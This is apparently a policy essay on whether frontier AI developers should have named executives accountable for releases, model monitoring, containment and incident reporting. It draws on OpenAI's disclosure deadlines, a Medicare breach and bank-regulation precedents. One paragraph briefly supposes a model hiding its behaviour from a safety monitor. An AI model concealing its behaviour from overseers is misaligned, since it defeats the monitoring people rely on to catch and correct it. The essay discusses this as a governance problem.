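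OpenAI has since set its own deadlines. Fried and Sabin report that it will publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, though the company may issue an initial notice first. The Medicare breach would have been such a case, so neither deadline would have applied, even though outsiders most need to hear quickly about incidents of this kind. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if managers overrule them on disclosure, but the process lets them go no further, whereas a UK senior manager has a personal duty to tell the regulator.

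### Whether developers should have a senior managers regime

Proposals for regulating AI developers mostly target companies. ARI wants federal minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, with no defence that a model "acted on its own". An article in Lawfare argues that frontier developers should share residual liability, partly because one company might be unable to pay for the damage it caused. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety documentation modelled on rules for nuclear energy, aviation software and other fields.

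No prominent proposal seems to include a full senior managers regime for developers, but legislators have considered parts of one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. SB 53 has no such requirement. In the UK, a private member's bill from Lord Holmes would require businesses that develop or use AI to designate an officer responsible for its safe use.

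A modest version of these rules would not require developers to hold a licence. Each large developer would give a public body the names of the executives who answer for releases, monitoring models in training, keeping them contained, and reporting incidents. Each executive would have to take reasonable steps in their area, and the developer would defer part of their pay for several years. The public body could fine executives but could not ban them at first.

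Methods for measuring AI risk are unsettled, which supports the objection that nobody knows what reasonable steps are in AI development. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, observed that the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions a regime would need largely don't exist yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes considerable disagreement over how to measure the risks. But a regulator can judge whether someone took reasonable steps without settled methods, as the PRA did when it decided, without needing an agreed science of bank computer migrations, that Abarca should have asked for an updated letter.

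Some of the failures at AI developers look just as ordinary. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company's incidents came partly from weak internal controls and partly from models improving faster than expected. Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. A regime could begin with ignored alarms, missing access controls and late notices. It should wait before punishing a manager whose monitor missed a model that was hiding its behaviour, because no one yet knows how often a competent manager's monitor would catch such a model.

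Expertise is also scarce. A regulator that had to approve a developer's head of safety would need staff who could tell a good candidate from a merely confident one, and the developers employ many of those people. That shortage is a good reason not to copy prior approval, but it matters less for the other conditions. Carnegie counts only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. If each named eight executives, the register would hold at most 80 people. Having so few developers creates a different problem. If they all skip the same test, a manager can argue that competent people skip it. Minimum standards like those ARI proposes would limit that defence.

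The risk of scapegoating depends on whom the company names as accountable. If OpenAI's head of safety had to answer for releases that its leadership decides on, that person could end up like Robinhood Crypto's compliance chief. The executive who can approve or block a release should answer for it, and the head of safety should answer only for the quality of the tests and for reporting the results honestly.

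Defensive conduct is harder to deal with. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to look back through old runs. An executive who faced a fine for what the search found might have postponed it or asked lawyers to keep the results privileged. The regulator would have to treat failing to look as a violation in itself, and be noticeably more lenient with managers who looked and reported promptly. Even then, some managers would decide that an undiscovered incident was safer for them than a reported one, so outside assessors would need access to the original logs as well as the company's summaries.

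Managers might also approve releases more slowly, and the delays would deprive AI users of some benefits. But Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". If he is right, the rule is working as intended when an executive holds back a model until someone has tested its monitor properly.
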